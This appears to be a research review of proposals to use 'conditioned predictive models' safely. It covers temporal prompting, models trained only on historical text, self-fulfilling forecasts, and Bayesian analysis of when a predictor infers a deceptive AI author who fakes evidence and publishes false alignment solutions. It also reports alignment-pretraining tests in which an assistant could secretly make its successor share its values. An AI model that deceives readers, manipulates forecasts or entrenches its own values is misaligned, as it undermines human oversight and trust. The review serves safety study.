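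They then used prompts to set a different year. With the best prompt, models named the requested year in 94.6% of tests, which covered 351 years, but their verb tenses matched it in only 1.7%. Further training on text with shifted years shifted the tenses to the target year in only one of eight models. So a model told that the year is 2050 may well give that year and then write "In 2040 there will be". The condition itself creates this incoherence, because it changes the date the author gives but not how the author writes.

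Asking for an earlier date has the advantage that researchers can check the answers. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told models to answer as if their knowledge ended in a given year. They succeeded about 82.5% of the time on average when the question asked directly about a fact, such as who was president, and about 70% of the time for words that had since changed their meaning, like "TikTok". The rate was only 19.2% for questions where later events mattered indirectly. One of these questions was when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. A model with a 2018 cutoff should answer 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay them until 2021.

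On these indirect questions, models trained to reason at length did much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half of the time, compared with less than 21% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Simply asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't have the same effect, as Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* They used the same kinds of questions and tested two other prompts. One had the model restate its cutoff date before answering, and the other had it first recall relevant facts from before the cutoff. These are the percentages of correct answers on the indirect questions:

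| Model | Cutoff instruction only | With "think step by step" | Restating the cutoff | Restating it, then recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 53.2 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 70.2 |

These rates are not comparable with those in the 2025 study, partly because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff. They suspect that ordinary step-by-step reasoning leads a model to recall later events, which then affect its answer. If so, the model is reasoning as someone from the present, despite the instruction. This fits the warning that the quality of predicted reasoning depends on whose reasoning is being predicted. A short reminder of who is supposed to be answering helped more than additional reasoning did.

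A model's style is also hard to change. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which giving a modern model samples of old prose did not make its writing match the period. Further training on such prose produced imitations that fooled simple automated judges but not human experts.

### Models that have read only old text

If prompts can't make a model forget text written after a certain date, developers can leave that text out of its training data. Hubinger and colleagues considered this as a way to keep a model from predicting a world full of AI systems, but worried that it would waste too much data. Several groups have since trained such models for other purposes. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In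 *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller model trained on 54 billion tokens.

Talkie does worse on standard tests than a twin that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web text with the same amount of computation. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. Much of the remaining difference may come from poor scans. In a controlled comparison, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and simple cleaning raised that to 70%. The gap is smaller with recent text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text from before a chosen date, and they came close to Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B in common sense and language comprehension.

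However, it is difficult to keep later information out of the training data. Talkie learned some facts about the Second World War and the United Nations because the filter missed documents with wrong dates or modern introductions. Labelling mistakes like these would also undermine prompts with future dates.

Such models also offer a test of whether predictors can see far ahead. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Surprise increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of that increase may come from new words rather than unforeseen events. Still, earlier research cited in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) also found that models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger does not fix this by itself. Predicting the general course of the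 1950s is much easier than writing a physics paper from 1955, so predictors seem far from being able to produce pages from the Alignment Forum of the future.

### Recognized prompts and the model's own text

An unlikely condition may also be recognizable as artificial. A model encounters real web pages from 2050 less often than prompts that pretend to be them, so a good predictor may treat the text as a prompt and continue it with more of the prompt. Users could try to hide the pretence, for example by having a second model reject any condition that looks artificial. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect this to work, because some things, like the prime factors in Yudkowsky's example, are much easier to check than to produce. A real page from the future might factor a famous number that nobody can factor today, which no prompt writer could fake. Leaving such details out may also look suspicious.

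They are more hopeful about models that recognize that a text is a prompt but still predict what would follow if it were real. They are unsure whether training will produce such models, but note that companies need to solve this problem anyway, since a chatbot that only extends the user's prompt is useless.

Chatbots now answer questions because post-training has taught them to expect prompts. That solves the commercial problem, but it isn't quite what Hubinger and colleagues wanted. If someone tells an assistant that it is 2050, the assistant usually plays along with the scenario instead of predicting what people would write in that year.

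A related failure can occur after the first few sentences, because a model reads its own output as it writes. If the output has features that only a model like it would produce, the most likely author is the model itself. Any continuation is then a correct prediction, so the condition no longer restricts the text. The essay on the assistant's character warned about the same circularity. The proposed solution is again for the model to treat its context as ordinary web text, whoever produced it. Hubinger and colleagues are as unsure about this as they are about recognized prompts, and again expect companies to have a reason to work on it.

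### Forecasts that change the outcome

People act on forecasts, so a forecast can cause the event it predicts. In the paper's example, a model predicts that the stock market will fall, its readers sell their shares and the market falls. If $f(x)$ is the probability of an event after people have read a forecast of $x$, an accurate forecast has to satisfy

$$x = f(x)$$

and this equation may have more than one solution. Suppose a bank's customers read a model's forecast of whether it will fail. If the forecast is 2%, hardly anyone withdraws money and the bank does have a 2% chance of failing. If the forecast is 99%, everyone withdraws and the chance is 99%. Each forecast is accurate once people have read it, and each can be part of a coherent set of probabilities, so neither accuracy nor coherence determines which one the model should give. The expected loss is 0.10 for the forecast of 2% and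 0.06 for the forecast of 99%. A model that picked the forecast with the lower loss would therefore ruin the bank.

Pretraining teaches a model neither to account for the influence of its predictions nor to ignore it, because those predictions never affect the documents it is learning to predict. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model that did account for its influence would favour predictions that make the world easier to predict. Such a world may be a bad one, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

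One reply from Hubinger and colleagues is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its forecast. People could commit to ignoring the model whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and the user would then condition on that result. This works less well if people read other models' predictions of the forecast. Another reply is to ask only about the past, which no forecast can change, but a model with information about its own existence may still give an account of the past that leads to it. Ideally, they would like a model whose predictions never take their own effects into account, but they don't know how to train one, or even how to define all the effects it should ignore. They rely on reasoning rather than experiments, so it's hard to say how likely the problem is in practice.

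### Competition with trained agents

A safe method does little good if developers abandon it for a more capable one. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought that predictors could compete with trained agents, because pretraining used the vast majority of the computation needed to train a language model. They guessed that later training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. If so, careful conditioning would require only some extra effort.

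They also hoped that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people prefer, would itself amount to conditioning. There is a mathematical reason to think so. Developers often add a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the pretrained model's probabilities. Korbak and others had shown in 2022 that the ideal result is a Bayesian update, which one can write as

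$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $p(x)$ is the pretrained model's probability for text $x$ and $r(x)$ is the reward. Suppose the pretrained model gives a careless answer a probability of 90% and a careful one 10%, and the careful one earns a reward of 1 and the careless one 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the careful answer rises to 45%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 99.96%.

With a weak penalty, the formula also allows extreme changes. If $\beta = 0.03$, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds by about 300 trillion, so a text with one chance in a billion can become almost certain. The result is still mathematically a conditioned predictor, but the user may have no idea what kind of author would write such a text. This can be unclear even with milder rewards. Hubinger and colleagues note that a reward for helpfulness could produce a helpful assistant or one that only pretends to be helpful.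 Real training also departs from the formula, since models often converge on one rewarded way of answering and rarely produce others that would score as well.

Predictors of people have disadvantages even if all this works. They can't safely do anything beyond what some group of people could do, and Hubinger and colleagues put that limit at roughly what highly capable people could achieve in five years. They may also split up a problem to suit a person's strengths rather than the model's. An assistant that predicts a person will claim to be human if asked. Safety also depends on every user, because trying a reckless prompt takes far fewer resources than training a model.

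The leading systems of 2026 are agents trained with reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks, so the proposal has so far been wrong about what the industry would build. Hubinger and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that their argument would no longer hold if something displaced pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Today's agents still start as pretrained predictors, but the training that follows is no longer a light adjustment, and choosing a trustworthy author in the prompt gives much less assurance about a system rewarded for getting results.

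It is unclear how much of the predictor survives post-training, and the evidence on dates is mixed. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that in the open OLMo 2 models, the year implied by verb tenses stayed about the same through post-training. The year the models named when asked varied from prompt to prompt at first, and settled on 2023 only after the first stage of post-training. They also found that the two years depend on different mechanisms. Some of the base model's assumptions therefore persist, but post-training doesn't act like a single condition on the date, which would have changed both years.

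Talkie shows how easily post-training can change the author a model imitates. Levine and colleagues wanted an assistant that wrote like someone from 1930, so they trained talkie on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides from the period. They then had a modern Claude model judge its answers and reinforced the ones Claude preferred. After this training, an earlier version of talkie answered in numbered lists like those in modern web articles.

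## When the likeliest author of excellent text is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues thought fictional textbooks and recognizable prompts could make a predictor less useful but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They worried much more about users asking for text so good that a person probably didn't write it. A predictor may then treat an AI as the likely author and continue the text as that AI would.

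They saw a possible sign of this in text-davinci-002. Given the heading "The future of AI" and greedy selection, the model wrote a few bland paragraphs about jobs and misuse, then credited the article to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author's name directly under the heading, the model gave "Sophia", which is ambiguous because it is also the name of a famous robot. The model may have credited an AI the first time because it picked up signs of AI authorship in its own paragraphs. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI had already post-trained the model, and the same prompt produced different text when they tried it again later.

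Their clearer example is chess. A predictor conditioned on an exceptionally strong game should have inferred in 1990 that exceptional people played it, but by 2022 that a computer did, because chess programs had become stronger than any person. The same change happens in any field, such as mathematics or programming, once AI systems produce most of its best work.

### How much of the web AI writes

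The weight a model gives to AI authors depends on how much text they write and how much more likely they are than people to write text as good as the prompt describes. The amount of AI text has risen quickly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

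Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found that a detector flagged only 10% of the English-language pages that the same archive collected in July 2026 for significant signs of AI authorship. Unlike Visokay and colleagues, they did not correct for the detector's errors. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, the share was over a third. The AI share of new articles may have levelled off. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI has been the main author of about half of new articles since early 2025.

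None of this shows that AI writes the best text on the web. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links, such as those of a dog-walking service and a pizza restaurant, but on only 11.6% of pages from the most central sites. Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 9% of .com pages for AI text, compared with 1% of .edu and .gov pages. For now, a university's web address in a prompt is probably evidence of a human author.

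The probability that an excellent text was written by an AI can depend more on how often AI systems write that well than on their share of all text. Suppose AI wrote 24% of all pages. If AI systems are a tenth as likely as people to produce text of the quality the prompt describes, the probability of an AI author is 3%. If they are ten times as likely, it is 76%.

### Why the AI's aims matter

Hubinger and colleagues think that text by people, even unusual people, is fairly safe, but that one can't assume this about text by AI systems in general, though some of it, such as a chess program's best games, is harmless. Suppose a user asks for a page from next year that solves the alignment problem. People are very unlikely to solve it that soon. A deceptive AI, however, might publish a false solution to manipulate whoever reads it, including people who read it early through a predictor. Both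 explanations for the page are improbable, but if deception is the more probable one, a good predictor will write the false solution.

The predictor can predict such an AI without having seen any text by one in training. It only has to represent the possibility that one exists, as many human writers already do, so it could predict deceptive superintelligences before any exist.

The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, but the researcher could use only tricks that a person can think of, and other people might notice them. For most of their analysis, Hubinger and colleagues assume that reading such an output is always fatal. That assumption is prudent for a model far more capable than its readers, but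 it seems too pessimistic for one about as capable as they are.

They also point out that the method may work only when it isn't needed. Predicting the text of future AI systems is fairly safe if those systems will probably be well-intentioned, but in that case the future was fairly safe anyway. If the systems will probably be malign, the predicted authors will probably be malign too. To reduce the danger, the user has to find conditions that make the predicted world safer than the real one.

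### How an improbable request favours deception

Let $D$ mean that a deceptive AI exists and can fake any observation, and let $t$ be the text the user asks for. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(D \mid t) = \frac{P(D)\,P(t \mid D)}{P(D)\,P(t \mid D) + P(\text{not } D)\,P(t \mid \text{not } D)}$$

Suppose the predictor gives $D$ a prior probability of 0.001. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such an AI could work out which observations users would ask for and arrange for them to appear, which makes $P(t \mid D)$ roughly 1. The second column below uses these numbers, and the other two weaken one assumption each:

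| Probability of the text without a deceptive AI | Prior 0.001, always fakes the text | Prior 0.001, fakes it 1% of the time | Prior 0.000001, always fakes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 50% | 9% |

If the AI can fake anything, a request is more likely than not to produce a deceptive author once the probability of the text coming from an ordinary source falls below the prior probability of a deceptive AI. Adding evidence to the request makes deception more likely. If only half of all real solutions would carry a certain endorsement, including it halves the probability of the text coming from an ordinary source. The AI can fake the endorsement too, so the odds of deception double. The same endorsement would have helped to rule out an April Fools' joke.

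The assumption of perfect faking is doubtful. One user may ask for a page on which researchers first solve alignment in 2027, and another for a page on which they first solve it in 2029. No AI can make both come true. The probabilities of mutually exclusive observations can't add up to more than 1, so if users write 100 such prompts, the AI can satisfy each one at most 1% of the time on average. The AI would also need a reason to care about predictors and their users. Hubinger and colleagues accept that if faking is less than certain, users can safely make less probable requests.

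Nobody knows what prior a real model has. The model's estimate matters even if the user has a better one, and it could be high if the model is uncertain about what AI companies have built in secret. The estimate presumably rises as AI improves, but better AI also makes excellent text more probable without any deception. If ordinary AI research tools raise that probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, the chance of a deceptive author falls from 99% to 50% in the second column. The author may then be one of those tools, and the user has to trust its aims too.

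### Conditions that make advanced AI unlikely

One remedy is to describe, in the prompt, a world in which nobody could have built a dangerous AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a disaster that destroys chip factories, a long slump in AI research, or even a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working. But each condition makes the prompt less probable, and an AI that already exists could fake evidence that the condition holds.

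Suppose the model gives a 0.1% chance that a deceptive AI already exists and a 5% chance that one will appear over the next ten years. People would write the requested text 1% of the time, and either AI would always fake it. Suppose also that the added condition rules out the future AI without changing what people can do:

| Added condition | Probability of the condition | Chance of a deceptive author |
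|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% |
| A long halt in AI progress | 20% | 33% |
| A nuclear war | 1% | 91% |

The halt helps because it isn't very improbable. The war rules out future AI just as well, but it is so improbable that a hidden AI faking the news becomes the better explanation for reports of a war. A user who thinks war is fairly likely could condition on it without knowing that the model assigns it a lower probability. Hubinger and colleagues think users could avoid this by first checking what probability the model assigns to the event, at least when the event is in the future.

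Asking only about the near future leaves less time for someone to build such an AI, but also less time for people to do the work. No condition on the future removes the risk from an AI that may already exist.

### Training data without AI authors

Training only on old text reduces that remaining risk, because text written up to 1913, for example, contains little evidence that deceptive AIs exist. But the resulting models are less capable. Luo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained on text up to 1913, correctly answered 43% of the easier multiple-choice science questions and 28% of the harder ones, compared with 77% and 52% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Talkie, trained on text from before 1931, could write some Python after seeing examples, but according to Levine and colleagues, its only correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. They estimate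 that enough historical text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is well short of what alignment research would require.

A 2021 cutoff would lose much less and still exclude nearly all AI text. But text from 2021 includes plenty of speculation about malign AI, and the model would become more out of date each year. A user could instead train on everything and ask about an alternative past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. Since the training data shows no such war happened, the model may treat the prompt as fiction or infer that someone manipulated the evidence.

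AI text can also return in post-training. The last stage of talkie's training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building every training answer from words in a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words like "the". They did use Claude to write questions for the first thousand answers, which people then checked.

Developers could also keep recent text and remove whatever AI wrote. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would learn that its "camera" never records AI output, even though AI exists in the world. Any AI text the filter misses contradicts this lesson. Suppose 24% of pages contain AI text, and a filter removes 95% of those pages and 1% of the rest. About 1.6% of the remaining pages still contain AI text. If AI text is 20 times as likely as human text to have the quality the user wants,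 the probability that an AI wrote a text of that quality is back up to 24%.

Real filters may do worse, especially outside English. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI text in other languages. A deceptive AI could get around even a perfect filter by persuading people to write what it wants.

### Worlds with trustworthy AI

If the author is going to be an AI, the user can try to make it a trustworthy one. The prompt might describe a world in which every major company builds AI by a method that experts consider safe. But the user then has to know which method is safe, and Hubinger and colleagues ask why anyone who knew that wouldn't use it in reality. One reason is that a prompt can describe conditions that are hard to arrange in reality, such as close cooperation between companies and much more thorough testing. The user can also write that a method worked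 without explaining it. This helps if the model assigns the method some chance of working, but if it assigns none, the claim is evidence of a mistake or a deception. Hubinger and colleagues see these conditions mainly as a backup in case an attempt to rule out AI authors fails.

Since 2023, researchers have tested a way to change what a model expects of AI without relying on the prompt. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One version used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added artificial documents to the ordinary text, amounting to about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose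 between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant could secretly make its successor loyal to its own values. These are the percentages of bad choices:

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
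| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Text about AI clearly affected the models' choices, and the good examples also helped in situations that the added documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that guessed at random would choose the bad action 50% of the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% may partly reflect a small model's failure to distinguish the options, though guessing can't explain the 9%.

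The effect of the good examples survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the post-trained model that had seen them made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had seen extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. The good examples lowered average scores across seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and their test asked models to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

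These results also don't quite address the worry about hidden authors, because the prompt identified the models as AI assistants, whereas a predictor asked for a brilliant research paper has to infer who wrote it. Better examples might make the inferred AI more trustworthy, but nobody has tested this with a prompt that implies an AI author without naming one. The method also conflicts with removing AI-written text, since language models wrote the added documents.

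*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which models became broadly misaligned under realistic training conditions. Standard safety training fixed this in chats but not when the models worked as agents. The problem disappeared when the researchers used further documents to break the association between exploiting flaws in a reward and being bad in general. *Alignment midtraining for animals* also reports Hubinger's 2025 suggestion that things could get much worse once models class themselves as superhuman AI, because text about superhuman AI looks far more negative. If so, a prompt for a superhuman reasoner could evoke those negative expectations. This is a conjecture, and Tice and colleagues' scenarios don't separate ordinary assistants from superhuman ones.

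### Short tasks and smaller requests

Users can also divide research into short tasks that people could plausibly finish soon. Suppose people have a 10% chance of completing one stage in the time the prompt allows. With a prior of 0.001 and perfect faking, the chance of a deceptive author is then about 1%. If the user runs three stages separately, the chance that at least one has a deceptive author is about 3%. But if the user puts each result into the next prompt, the improbable advances accumulate, and the chance rises to 50% with three stages and 99% with five. This remedy therefore suits only work that can be split into independent parts, which rules out much research.

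The risk also accumulates across separate runs. If each run has an independent chance $p$ of a deceptive author, the first one appears after about $1/p$ runs on average. At 1% per run, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is 63%. If the model's predictions effectively fix whether deceptive AI will exist and only the user is unsure, the total risk doesn't grow this way, because either every run has a deceptive author or none does.

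When the runs are independent and answer the same question, taking a majority vote can help. With 11 runs and a 9% chance of deception in each, deceptive authors form a majority about once in 6,000 votes. At 50% per run, they form a majority half the time, and at 99%, almost always. Hubinger and colleagues add that voting doesn't protect against a single bad output that can do damage before anyone compares it with the others, for instance by attacking the computer it runs on.

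The simplest remedy is to ask only for work within the model's ability, because asking for more makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without making the work any better. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest writing a series of increasingly ambitious prompts and stopping when the results no longer improve. This requires judging the results reliably, which is easy for chess but hard for alignment research. A more modest request would be to ask the model how to condition it safely, since people are more likely to work that out than to solve alignment as a whole. But the user still needs some reason to believe that the model is predicting an answer written by a person.

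Another option is to accept any author but use only answers that a computer can check, such as formal mathematical proofs. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because few useful outputs take that form and a person who reads one may still be open to manipulation. Checking for coherence doesn't help either, because a deceptive author can give probabilities that pass a program's test for Dutch books.

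### The human limit on safe conditioning

Hubinger and colleagues would trust a predictor used without precautions only up to the level of what a typical person might write. They hope that careful conditioning can raise this limit to the best that any conceivable group of people could produce. Almost any prompt that elicits better text than that will imply an AI author. Better prediction doesn't raise this limit, which depends on what people could plausibly write.

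Some idealized authors fall within the limit. A team of careful statisticians with five years to check each other's work would be better than any writer in the training data, but people could form such a team. A perfect reasoner falls outside the limit, and consistency alone can reveal that the author isn't human. Suppose a careful human forecaster answers a group of related questions without contradiction 95% of the time. The chance of answering 100 groups without contradiction is 0.6%. If a machine that never contradicts itself wrote 1% of such documents, 100 consistent groups raise the probability of a machine author from 1% to 63%.

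That machine might be a harmless program that adjusts probabilities until they are consistent. But the prompt doesn't specify this, so the model has to infer the rest of the author's character from whatever accompanies flawless reasoning in its training data. A user who mainly wants coherent forecasts can avoid the problem by describing a competent person and correcting the probabilities afterwards with a separate program.

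Greedy selection can bring the problem back even when the prompt specifies only a competent person. As a long document grows, the model conditions on more of its own flawless answers, which look less and less like that person's work.
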